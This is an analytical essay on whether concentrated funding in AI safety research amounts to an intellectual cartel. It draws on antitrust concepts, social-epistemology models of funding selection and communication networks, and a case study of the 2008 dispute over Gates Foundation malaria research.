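Shared standards can be legitimate too. The FTC accepts that professional associations may adopt reasonable ethical codes, and few people would object if funders agreed not to pay for fabricated data. It helps to ask whether a standard concerns how people work or what they conclude, but this doesn't settle every case. For example, funders might agree to avoid research that speeds up dangerous AI, then disagree with applicants about which research does that.

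People have applied "cartel" more loosely to research, as in the 2008 dispute over Gates-funded malaria research. Bauer (2004), in *Science in the 21st Century*, uses "research cartels" for scientific organisations that control funding and deny it to unorthodox work. But one large funder could do that without an agreement with anyone else.

### What else it might be

A field with one dominant funder is a monopsony, economists' term for a market with one dominant buyer. PoolCorp, the largest American distributor of swimming pool products, shows what such a buyer can do. According to the FTC, it announced that it would not deal with manufacturers that also supplied new distributors hoping to compete with it. A dominant funder could similarly refuse to fund any group that took a rival's money. That would be an abuse of power and might do as much damage as a cartel, but the remedy would be different.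 Because the funder would be acting alone, there would be no agreement to break up, but more donors would help.

A school of thought is a group of scholars who share basic assumptions and a style of reasoning. Stigler belonged to the Chicago school of economics, known for its trust in markets. Its members could reach similar conclusions without an agreement because they started from similar premises.

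An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who also want to influence policy. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a set of papers on the subject, listed four things that its members share:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy project.

One of Haas's examples is the network of experts who worked to protect the ozone layer. They framed the issue for negotiators and won their preferred outcome. Winning an argument in government is therefore not by itself a sign of a cartel, even if the losing side feels shut out. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applies Haas's concept to AI researchers in general, not only those who work on safety, and thinks their activism succeeded partly because they shared a coherent culture. (Belfield worked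 at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.) If this is right, some of the unity that critics find sinister is an ordinary reason experts are persuasive.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) separates two problems that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves its members poorly informed because it omits relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would keep him up to date on opera and ballet, but he might miss developments in rap, or his country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, members trust one another far more than outsiders because they have been taught to see outsiders as unreliable or dishonest, and accepting this view is part of belonging. Nguyen's example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh,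 who taught listeners to distrust the mainstream media.

The difference matters because a good argument from outside can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expect outsiders to attack them. Other scholars use "echo chamber" differently, and Carey and Ventham (2024) found definitions that ranged from an entire epistemic community to a single blog.

Advocacy coalitions come closest to cartels because their members do coordinate. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* gives the standard definition, from the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith: people in various positions who share a belief system and show "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. The doctors, charities and officials who campaigned together for smoking bans are an example. Such a coalition tries to defeat its rivals in public, and it doesn't need to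 cut off their funding or punish members who leave. Accusations of conspiracy warrant caution because of the "devil shift", which Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe as the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice. AI safety advocates and their critics are presumably both prone to it.

A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another far more than they cite others working on the same subject, which inflates their apparent importance. Journal Citation Reports, which ranks journals by how often they are cited, suspends journals for this. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (2021) presents an algorithm that identified more than half of the suspended journals in or before the year they were suspended. But an algorithm can't determine why people cite each other. Iztok Fister Jr, who helped design a different detection method, told Retraction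 Watch (2017) that there is "often a very thin line" between a citation cartel and colleagues whose work is related, and that people will always have to review the cases in depth. The John Locke Foundation's *Martin Center Column Critiques Citation Cartels* (2019) uses the term more loosely, for scholars who recommend only their allies to journalists and belittle opposing research without refuting it.

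| Arrangement | What holds it together | How outsiders lose out | Does it require an agreement to exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual cartel | An agreement, backed by penalties | Members jointly deny them money, posts or a hearing | Yes |
| Monopsony | One funder's money | The funder turns them down and few others can pay | No |
| School of thought | Assumptions and methods | Members find their work unconvincing | No |
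| Epistemic community | Expertise, values and a policy aim | Officials listen to the experts instead | No |
| Epistemic bubble | Habit and friendship | Nobody hears them | No |
| Echo chamber | Distrust of outsiders | Members hear them but don't believe them | No |
| Advocacy coalition | Beliefs and joint campaigning | They lose the policy fight | No, though members coordinate |
| Citation cartel | Mutual citation | Their work looks less important | Usually at least a tacit one |

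These categories can overlap. A field might have one dominant funder, a common policy aim and a bubble without its members ever having agreed to exclude anyone.

### The five tests

No court, regulator or scholarly body has set a test for an intellectual cartel. The five questions below draw on the economics, law and philosophy already described, and someone else might reasonably choose different ones.

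1. Can a refused applicant find money elsewhere? This comes from the economics of entry, since a cartel can't restrict anything if its customers can easily go to an outsider. If applicants whom the main funder rejects often get money from other sources and carry on, that points towards a dense network, meaning a group with many mutual ties and shared views whose members decide for themselves and can dissent or leave without penalty. If good projects regularly die after one refusal, the main funder has a great deal of power, though it may not share that power with anyone.

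2. Do funders agree on what not to fund? The source is the law on boycotts and plus factors. A shared blacklist, or a promise not to support anyone whom another funder has refused, would be strong evidence of a cartel. Funders who regularly back each other's rejects are probably deciding for themselves.

3. Does dissent cost people grants, posts or access? Stigler's argument about enforcement suggests this one. It counts towards a cartel if critics lose support that equally good but loyal researchers keep. It counts against one if prominent critics keep their grants and jobs.

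4. Can newcomers with other views enter? Cartels try to keep competitors out, and the philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, gives a further reason to care about this. Assumptions that everyone in a community shares escape criticism, so the community needs people who don't share them. A healthy result would be new groups that reject the main funders' assumptions and still find money and an audience. If newcomers succeed only after adopting the house view, the field is closed, whether or not anybody planned it.

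5. Does criticism change decisions? This also comes from Longino, who set out four conditions for criticism to do its job. A community needs recognised places to publish criticism. It has to respond to criticism and sometimes change as a result, which Longino calls "uptake". It needs public standards that critics can appeal to. And it needs "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which roughly means that people get a hearing because of what they know and not because of their rank or wealth. A funder that sometimes drops a programme or revises an estimate after an outsider's objection does well here. One that publishes every objection and never acts on any does badly.

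Longino lets a community keep an assumption that critics have shown to lack firm support, provided that its members admit this and become less confident in it. An AI safety funder could therefore pass this test without giving up its belief that AI might cause extinction, but it would have to be able to name some objections that had changed its plans.

The tests don't all have the same weight. Agreement among funders and penalties for dissent are part of the definition, so a group with neither isn't an intellectual cartel, however badly it does on the other tests. A monopsony could easily fail the tests for alternatives and newcomers, and an echo chamber would fail the test for criticism.

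Refusals are also hard to interpret. Suppose five funders each reject nine applicants in ten and decide independently. An average applicant then has a 59% chance of being rejected by all five (0.9<sup>5</sup>), so five refusals are common. A stronger applicant, with a 50% chance at each funder, would be rejected by all five only about 3% of the time. Even then, the five refusals would be weak evidence of a blacklist, because the funders might all have noticed the same flaw.

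### Why concentrated money and shared beliefs don't settle it

Critics of AI safety's funders tend to start with how few donors there are. In competition law, concentration can be evidence for or against collusion. Leslie (2025) explains that courts treat a concentrated market as a sign of collusion because a few firms can more easily strike a deal, enforce it and hide it. But courts have also treated concentration as a reason to doubt collusion, because a few firms that watch each other closely may be able to keep prices high without a deal.

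The number of donors proves little, because most small research fields have few donors, whether or not those donors collude. The probability method of Kovacic and colleagues helps to show this, here with invented figures whose exact values don't matter much. Suppose that 90% of intellectual cartels depend on a few donors, and so do 80% of dense networks in small fields. Someone who thought a cartel 20% likely should raise that estimate only to about 22% on learning that a field has few donors. Now suppose that shared blacklists turn up in 30% of cartels but only 1% of dense networks. Finding one should raise the same 20% estimate to about 88%.

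Shared belief has the same weakness, because people who see little danger in AI seldom enter the field as donors or researchers. A funder can also narrow the range of opinions in a field by choosing whom to pay, even if nobody changes their mind or agrees to anything.

Nguyen imagines somebody who believes in the Paleo diet and picks a circle of trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement gives him no reason to be more confident in the diet, because he chose them for it. In the same way, a consensus among researchers whom a funder picked partly for their views is weak evidence both that those views are true and that a cartel exists.

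### Three invented cases

Two hypothetical foundations, Ash and Birch, compare notes every month. Ash turns down a research group and tells Birch that the group's methods are poor, and Birch turns it down too. This could be ordinary due diligence, which saves Birch some work and perhaps a bad grant. But regular contact also lets colluding funders check that everyone is keeping to their agreement. Birch's other decisions help distinguish the two. If Birch funds a fair number of the groups it knows Ash refused, it is treating Ash's opinion as advice. If it had already approved a group and reversed itself after learning only that Ash had said no, that would be a plus factor. An email promising not to fund groups Ash rejects would be stronger evidence than monthly calls, however many there were.

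In the second case, a researcher whom Ash has funded for two years publishes an essay attacking Ash's view of AI risk. Six months later Ash declines to renew her grant and says that her work is poor. The timing looks bad, but critics can do poor work too. One would want to know whether staff had complained about her results before the essay appeared, and whether Ash had also dropped loyal grantees with similar results. If Ash renewed their grants, it probably punished her for dissent. Even so, this would be one funder behaving badly. It would start to look like a cartel if Birch, which had been happy with her work, dropped her at Ash's request.

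Finally, the organisers of a conference might invite only people who already agree with them. If they just invited their friends, the conference is a bubble, and they should give little weight to any consensus it reaches. But they might have a decent reason, because specialists can't get far if they have to keep arguing over first principles. Leaving critics out does little harm if they can speak at other meetings and the organisers read their work. If the same few funders pay for every important meeting in the field and have agreed to keep certain critics out of all of them, those critics have lost their chance to be heard, and the word "cartel" is fair.

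## How funding can narrow a field without any agreement

A funder can change which views are common in a field without persuading anybody. Researchers who win grants keep working, publish and train students, while some of those who lose move to other work. If researchers with one view win more often, their view becomes more common through this selection effect.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 researchers hold view A and 50 hold view B. In each round of grants, 60% of group A and 30% of group B win, and each winner trains one successor who holds the same view. Nobody leaves or switches sides. The first round adds 30 researchers to group A and 15 to group B, which raises A's share from 50% to 55%.

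| Rounds completed | Researchers with view A | Researchers with view B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 65 | 55% |
| 2 | 128 | 85 | 60% |
| 3 | 205 | 110 | 65% |
| 4 | 328 | 143 | 70% |
| 5 | 524 | 186 | 74% |

The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.23, every round. After ten rounds, A would have 89% of the field.

Group B's share of the field falls by almost half in the first five rounds, even though the group nearly quadruples in size. Because the group is growing, its members might not feel that anyone was driving them out, and the funder could truthfully point to more than 130 grants to B researchers.

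How fast this happens depends heavily on the assumptions. If everyone who fails to win a grant leaves, A's share reaches 67% after one round and 97% after five. If the success rates are 50% and 40% and nobody leaves, A's share is only 59% after five rounds. The effect is also weaker if students often disagree with their teachers.

### Heart drugs and industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that something like this contributed to one of the worst drug disasters in American history. Arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent heart attacks. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias,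 which took days or weeks and cost far less.

Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. Researchers with other views attended but didn't get a platform. Industry-funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and gradually even people without industry funding adopted their method. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. By one estimate the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

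As Holman and Bruner put it, the companies had hired researchers for views they already held. Bribery is a poor explanation, because Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

The history doesn't fit that theory neatly, because Winkle did change his mind. He began to investigate deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts. The cancellations look like a penalty for dissent, and the manufacturers' conference looks like coordination. But each company had its own reason to stop paying Winkle, so the cancellations don't show that the companies had agreed to drop him.

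Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation that rules out corruption. In it, 20 researchers have to decide whether a drug is better than no treatment. The drug is actually worse, because patients do well 45% of the time with it and 50% of the time without it.

1. In each round, researchers test whichever option they currently think is better. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.
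2. Their methods differ. One researcher's way of measuring success may make the drug look better than it is, while another's makes it look worse.
3. They also differ in productivity, from 50 to 100 trials a round.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a productive researcher.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points.

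The company's money adds to the flattering data that everyone reads and gives the recipients more successors. For example, a researcher who runs 75 trials a round and gets money for another 100 becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs 75. AI safety may resemble this part of the model quite closely, because donors pay for training programmes such as MATS.

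Even modest funding made the simulated community significantly less likely to reach the right answer, and more funding reduced that likelihood further. No researcher in the simulation distorted a result, because grants did not affect how researchers interpreted evidence. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no influence because it had no basis for selecting some over others. A variety of methods therefore does not always protect a field from bias.

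Zócalo Public Square describes a similar case in nutrition, in which the sugar industry funded Harvard researchers who were already convinced that fat was to blame for heart disease. The researchers said the money didn't affect their work, and they could have been right even if it greatly influenced the field.

### Why a second funder may not help

The community became less reliable when Holman and Bruner added an independent public agency to their model, although one would expect such an agency to dilute the company's influence. The agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, whatever they conclude.

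In the simulation, researchers start with between 50 and 100 trials a round, so about half reach the 75 needed for the agency's money on their own. If the company pays for 20 extra trials, a recipient needs to start with only 55, and about 90% of recipients start with more than that. The agency is trying to reward merit, but much of what it rewards comes from the company's money.

The community did much better when the agency judged productivity without counting company-funded trials, but that may be hard in practice. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that the agency would have to know which work the company had paid for, and that scientists' disclosures of such ties are seriously flawed.

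The result matters because the usual remedy for a dominant funder is to find more donors, and that helps a rejected applicant only if some of them choose differently. A new donor to AI safety might sensibly judge applicants by their publications and previous positions. But if Coefficient Giving's grants paid for many of these, the new donor may end up repeating Coefficient Giving's choices.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubted that a real company could know in advance which methods would favour its product, so their simulated company had to try out 100 scientists and learn from the results whom to fund again. To the researchers' surprise, the company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and sometimes led them to the opposite conclusion. When a second funder gave out money at random, the company needed a greater variety of methods to succeed.

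There is some evidence for this kind of bias. Reviews that combine many clinical studies find that industry-sponsored research favours the sponsor's product significantly more often than independent research does, though its methods are at least as good by the usual measures. This pattern would be expected if companies choose among honest researchers, but it would also appear if they left unfavourable results unpublished.

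A funder can also influence a field by choosing its questions. In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor (2024) study companies that pay for accurate research on a convenient subject. Coca-Cola, for instance, funded research on exercise, which may lead people to blame obesity on inactivity and overlook sugary drinks. Even a perfectly rational reader can be misled this way. Critics who say that AI safety distracts from present harms have a similar worry. They would have to show that safety research takes attention away from those harms and that the harms deserve more of it, but not that any of the research is wrong.

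### Tightly connected fields

A field can also settle on the wrong answer because its members talk to each other too much. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagined four medical researchers considering a new treatment. They put the chance that it's better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who think it's probably better try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly disappointing results, which happens 16% of the time in this example.

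If all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher drops to 46%, and nobody tries the new treatment again. They can't learn anything about it from more work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, researchers repeatedly choose the option they think is better, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. Zollman compared a ring, where each researcher sees the results of only two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone sees everything. He ran each 10,000 times. Researchers in the ring were more likely to find the better option, but they took much longer. In a complete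 network, a run of bad luck discourages everyone at once, whereas in a ring someone usually hasn't seen the bad results and keeps trying the option.

The group may wrongly give up on a new option, but it won't stick with a worse one, because continued testing eventually shows that it's worse. So Zollman's result lends little support to critics who think AI safety researchers cling to a mistaken new idea. It would better fit a complaint that researchers dropped a promising approach too early.

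The effect is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman's two options had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2% when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also small in groups of 100 with Zollman's original success rates. The complete network found the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

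The "Zollman effect", as Rosenstock and colleagues call it, therefore appears mainly when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than reducing communication, such as having some stubborn researchers who keep testing unpopular ideas.

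In a recent survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman accepts that variety matters little when problems are easy, and says there's no simple rule for whether more connections are good or bad. Experiments have found that people solving hard problems in groups sometimes do better with less information about each other's attempts. But researchers haven't tested many of the models' other predictions about large groups. A more recent theoretical paper, *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), identifies one effect that favours sparse networks and another that favours dense ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the information people have.

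AI safety is a fairly small field with little data on its biggest question, and both features make the Zollman effect more plausible. But researchers in these models learn from repeated successes and failures, which isn't possible with human extinction. The models fit narrower questions better, such as which of two methods more often catches a misbehaving AI system.

### Refusals that follow refusals

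Zollman's survey also describes information cascades, in which people sensibly copy each other and the group ends up wrong. In his example, people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and then announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the other two announcements tip the balance towards red. So the fourth person says "red" as well, and nobody later in the line learns about the two blue marbles.

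The third announcement added very little information, because once two people had said "red", the third would have said it whatever they drew. In laboratory versions of the game, groups do waste information this way, although some people ignore the others and trust their own draw.

Grantmakers who hear about each other's decisions could do the same. A fourth funder might like a proposal but turn it down because three others had. To the applicant, this would look just like a blacklist. Identical refusals are therefore even weaker evidence of an agreement, and an applicant with four refusals may have had only one or two independent opinions. Funders could reduce the problem by writing down their own view before asking what anyone else decided, and by sharing their reasons as well as their verdicts.

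### Would a lottery do better?

If selection is the problem, one solution is for funders to select less. Avin tested this in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, using a model of a field with a single central funder. Avin wrote the paper at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, but its subject is scientific funding in general. In the model, every possible project is a point on a landscape. Similar projects are close together, and the height of a point represents how important the project's discoveries would be. Scientists work on grants of two to seven years, then try to move to a more important project nearby.

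The landscape changes as they work. Once somebody finishes a project, there is nothing to gain from repeating it. A major discovery makes similar projects less novel, but it also creates a new hill at random somewhere else. Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund over 50 simulated years:

- Peer review chooses the most important projects among those similar enough to earlier work for reviewers to judge.
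- An "old boys" rule renews the original scientists' grants for ever and admits nobody new.
- A lottery picks among all the applicants at random.
- "Triage" gives half the money to the best projects that reviewers can judge, and distributes the other half by lottery among projects that they can't.

On large landscapes, the lottery and triage produced much more important research than peer review or the old boys did. New hills usually appeared where reviewers couldn't see them, and only random choice sent anyone there. When the landscape changed in all these ways, the lottery did about as well as an imaginary funder who knew the current value of every project. Random choice helped less on small landscapes, and in *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, a shorter account of the model, the lottery did slightly worse on them than peer review.

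The results depend heavily on how far a project can be from earlier work before reviewers can no longer judge it. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could judge projects up to two or three steps away, and triage still led at four or five. Avin argues that two steps is realistic, citing research by Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers' scores for grant proposals fell sharply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new.

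The model favours lotteries by assuming that all scientists are equally skilled and that every project succeeds, so a lottery can't waste money on someone incompetent. A real lottery could, which is probably why most real proposals screen out weak applications first. Avin says that nobody should base policy directly on one idealised model.

Like Avin's model, *Theoretical research without projects* (2018) supports the case against relying too much on past winners. It shows mathematically that favouring previously funded researchers can leave a field producing only a tiny fraction of the science the same money could have produced.

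A lottery needs a pool of applicants, so it would be awkward for Coefficient Giving, whose view of the field depends partly on whom its investigators know. It could more easily try a lottery in its open calls, though it would presumably still want to exclude projects that might make AI more dangerous.

A powerful funder can also protect variety on purpose. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, suggest that funders should put most of their money into the most promising ideas but reserve smaller sums for unpopular ones. They also suggest that funders should coordinate, so that if one spends everything on a single topic, others cover what it neglects. Such coordination would widen a field, so evidence that AI safety's donors discuss their plans could count for or against the cartel charge, depending on what they do with the information.

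### If the funder is right

In these models, a selection effect needs neither an agreement nor a penalty, so critics who show that donors have narrowed AI safety research haven't shown that there is a cartel. But the common defence that donors never colluded, even if proven, isn't enough to answer the complaint about narrowness, just as the heart patients would have been no better off if every company had made its decisions alone.

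But the models can't show that any particular field has gone wrong. Holman and Bruner assume that the company's drug is worse than no treatment, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto make a similar assumption. A real donor may favour a view because the evidence supports it. Suppose group A in the worked example thinks smoking causes lung cancer and group B thinks it doesn't. A's rise from 50% to 74% would then be progress, and a funder who insisted on equal success rates would be wasting money. Wu and O'Connor make the same point about climate science, where they see no reason to keep promoting the view that humans aren't warming the planet.

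A drug company also profits from a favourable result whether or not it's true. A donor who wants to prevent extinction has more reason to care whether the danger is real, since money spent on an imaginary danger saves nobody. This difference is only partly reassuring, because the selection effect in Holman and Bruner's simulation would be just as strong if the company sincerely believed in its drug.

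The heart researchers eventually had a trial that counted deaths. There is no such test for extinction risk, so if AI safety's funders had selected for a mistaken view, it could last much longer, and critics would find it hard to show that it was wrong.

It should be easier to find out whether selection is happening at all. In the worked example, nobody's opinion changes, and A gains only because its members train more newcomers. Surveys that followed the same researchers for several years could check for this pattern. If established researchers kept their views while newcomers increasingly shared the funder's, selection would be a likely explanation, although newcomers might also have seen better evidence before they chose a side. If established researchers moved towards A too, either the evidence persuaded them or they were worried about their grants. A single survey of how many people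 in the field agree can't distinguish these possibilities.

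## The malaria research "cartel" dispute of 2008

The best-known use of the word "cartel" for scientists who share a funder comes from malaria research. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation put about $1.2 billion into malaria between 2000 and early 2008. Research spending in the 1990s had averaged $84 million a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). The foundation's total works out to roughly $150 million a year, but some of it went to fighting the disease in the field, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Cascade PBS's *The Lancet critique* (2009) reports that total research spending tripled during the Gates era.

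### Kochi's memo

Arata Kochi ran the malaria programme of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that advises governments on which treatments to adopt. In February 2008 the New York Times obtained a memo in which he told WHO's director general that the world's top malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because each one's research funding was linked to that of others in the group. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, Kochi complained that the scientists therefore had an interest in protecting each other's work, and that WHO struggled to get an independent opinion of it. He also feared that the Gates Foundation's dominance could end WHO's role in making policy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008). The foundation replied that it held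 no researchers captive and actively encouraged outside review.

Kochi was not a neutral witness. WHO was competing for influence with newer and richer organisations, and he disagreed with the foundation about priorities, preferring to spend more on mosquito nets. He was also combative. Science (2006) reported that within three months of taking the job, he had given drug companies an ultimatum over a malaria drug and threatened to name and shame 18 of them. But his memo gave a specific example, which makes his accusation easier to check than most of this kind.

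### The treatment for infants

The example was intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi). Health workers give babies a full dose of a malaria drug at two or three routine vaccination visits, whether or not the babies are infected. The usual drug is sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP), which cost 13 to 23 cents a dose in 2009, according to Citizen News' *Malaria Control Method Could Prevent 6 Million New Infant Cases* (2009).

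In the first trial, conducted in Tanzania and reported in 2001, IPTi cut malaria cases by 59%. Few other ways of preventing malaria were available, and the result caused great excitement. In 2003 researchers from several countries formed the IPTi Consortium, which received $28 million from the Gates Foundation, according to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Intermittent preventive treatment for malaria control*. Its members expected to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005.

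None of the later trials matched the first. The fullest history of the dispute, by Cruz and Walt, in *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy*, lists the results along with who paid for them:

| Trial site | Main funders | Reduction in malaria cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ifakara, Tanzania | WHO's tropical diseases programme | 59% |
| Navrongo, Ghana | UK government | 30% |
| Manhiça, Mozambique | IPTi Consortium and a Spanish bank's foundation | 21% |
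| Kumasi, Ghana | German government | 21% |
| Tamale, Ghana | German government and a Berlin hospital | 32% |
| Lambaréné, Gabon | IPTi Consortium and German government | 23%, not statistically significant |

The trials that Gates money paid for look slightly worse than the rest, though one would expect them to look better if the money had biased the results. The consortium also paid for a trial in northern Tanzania, where many parasites resisted SP, and its researchers reported in the Lancet that SP gave no protection there.

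In October 2006 a WHO expert group recommended IPTi for places where SP still worked, although three of the trials were unpublished. Early in 2007 the Kumasi and Tamale teams reported some severe skin reactions and signs that anaemia rebounded after treatment. WHO cancelled the meeting that was due to give final approval. In October 2007 the expert group met again and declined to recommend general use, citing safety, drug resistance and doubts about how well IPTi prevented severe malaria.

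Many in the consortium thought WHO was stalling, and they blamed Kochi's influence. They had some grounds for impatience, because WHO had been less cautious in 2000, when it recommended a similar treatment for pregnant women on very limited evidence. But the consortium had also planned as if WHO would approve. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reports that one interviewee recalled a date called the "green line", on which the researchers would hand over their evidence and WHO would give the go-ahead.

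The consortium had helped set up an office inside WHO's malaria programme, the Policy Platform, to prepare the evidence for review. Many interviewees later saw this as a conflict of interest, because WHO was supposed to judge the consortium's work. WHO had agreed to the arrangement, so it shares the blame for the lack of independence that Kochi complained about.

### The Institute of Medicine's review

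In June 2007, while the WHO process was stalled, the Gates Foundation commissioned a separate review from the Institute of Medicine, an American body that gives expert advice on health. The foundation's project officer addressed the committee as the review's sponsor at its January 2008 meeting, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Appendix D Meeting Agenda*.

Myron Levine, who directed the University of Maryland's Center for Vaccine Development, chaired the committee. In 2000 he spoke for a five-year measles vaccine project that the foundation had asked his team to take on, according to the Gates Foundation (2000). In 2006 the foundation gave his university $30.3 million for research on childhood diarrhoea, in a 68-month grant that covered the whole period of the review. The Gates Foundation's *University of Maryland, Baltimore* (2006) doesn't name Levine as a recipient, but a later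 grant of $5.6 million, also for diarrhoea research, went directly to his centre. The centre announced that grant six weeks before the January meeting, according to FDAnews' *Gates Foundation Awards Research Grant to UM Medical School* (2007). Two other committee members worked at the same centre.

None of these grants was for IPTi, and a vaccine specialist was a sensible choice to assess a treatment that babies get at vaccination visits. But the chairman's centre depended partly on funding from the organisation that had requested and paid for the review and funded the research it covered. A committee worried about appearances could have found a chairman without Gates money. Four of the consortium's leading figures were scheduled to speak for just over three hours in total, while WHO's malaria programme had 45 minutes, though the consortium would naturally get more time because it had done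 most of the studies.

The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* concluded in mid-2008 that IPTi was "worthy of continued investment" for infants at high risk in areas with moderate or high transmission. It also warned of possible problems with drug supply, resistance and public acceptance. The endorsement was fairly mild, and people D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed didn't think it influenced WHO. Some thought the foundation had undermined WHO by requesting the assessment.

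### What happened to the treatment

Reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials, were more doubtful. According to Brieger (2008) in *IPTi still in limbo, doubts remain*, they concluded in May 2008 that nobody knew whether preventive drugs had harmful long-term effects, such as interfering with children's natural immunity to malaria. But they also cited a 2005 study in which children stayed better protected long after the drug had left their bodies.

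In 2009 researchers pooled six trials and found that IPTi cut malaria cases by 30% and anaemia by 21% in the first year of life. Many of them had run the trials themselves, so the analysis was not an independent check. A later Cochrane analysis of nine trials also found fewer cases, and GiveWell considers that evidence strong. But the trials were too small to show whether IPTi saves lives, and a large study in southern Tanzania found no effect on child survival. The CDC, the American public health agency, wrote that IPTi could save tens of thousands of lives a year, which went beyond what the trials had shown.

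Kochi had left his post by early 2009. WHO's expert group recommended IPTi that April, when the malaria programme had an acting director. The new director, Robert Newman, came from CDC and took over in July. He was in charge when WHO issued its formal recommendation in March 2010, but the main scientific decision came before he took over. This order of events doesn't quite fit one version of the story, in which a member of the consortium replaced Kochi and WHO then approved the treatment.

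Newman was close to the consortium, whether or not he formally belonged to it. He had written a 2007 review of the treatment, *Intermittent preventive therapy for malaria*, with the consortium's coordinator, and he co-wrote the pooled analysis. The overlap became more obvious in 2014, when Pedro Alonso, a leader of the consortium that Kochi had called a cartel, took Kochi's old post as head of WHO's malaria programme. This may not be sinister, since few people in a small field have the experience for such a job.

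A comment in the Lancet called WHO's choice of SP "a close call", according to Medical News Today. By about 2013 only Burkina Faso had adopted IPTi, and a decade after WHO's recommendation still only one country had it as national policy, according to Malaria Consortium's *Reducing malaria morbidity in infants through intermittent preventive treatment in Nigeria*. In 2021 GiveWell's staff wrote in *IPTi for malaria* that they knew of no organisation delivering IPTi, and they recommended a small grant to find out whether two countries could deliver it.

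Interest in the treatment has since revived. Researchers have worked with governments on pilots in Benin, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Mozambique, according to MESA, a malaria research network. WHO now calls a broader version of the treatment perennial malaria chemoprevention, and its *World malaria report 2025* (2025) includes it among the core effective interventions. SP, the drug that caused many of the earlier problems, is still the standard choice.

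### The five tests

Researchers could get money from funders other than the Gates Foundation. The British and German governments and WHO paid for important trials, and the German-funded ones produced the safety warning that stopped the approval. This is evidence against a cartel, though a list of completed trials can't show how many proposals were abandoned because the foundation rejected them.

The evidence of agreement among funders is weak, because Kochi complained about one foundation. The consortium did unite separate organisations, including WHO's tropical diseases programme and UNICEF, behind a written plan to study and promote a treatment. But neither history of the dispute reports that they promised to withhold money from anyone who favoured a different treatment.

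Cruz and Walt found worry about penalties for dissent but no clear case of punishment. Some people feared that junior researchers would be too intimidated to ask questions. Others pointed out that their institutions had separate Gates grants, which might make them careful, and one spoke of "a party line" in favour of IPTi. Yet some consortium members openly opposed lobbying for the treatment. Kochi's loss of his job would matter a great deal if the foundation had caused it, but the timing alone can't show that.

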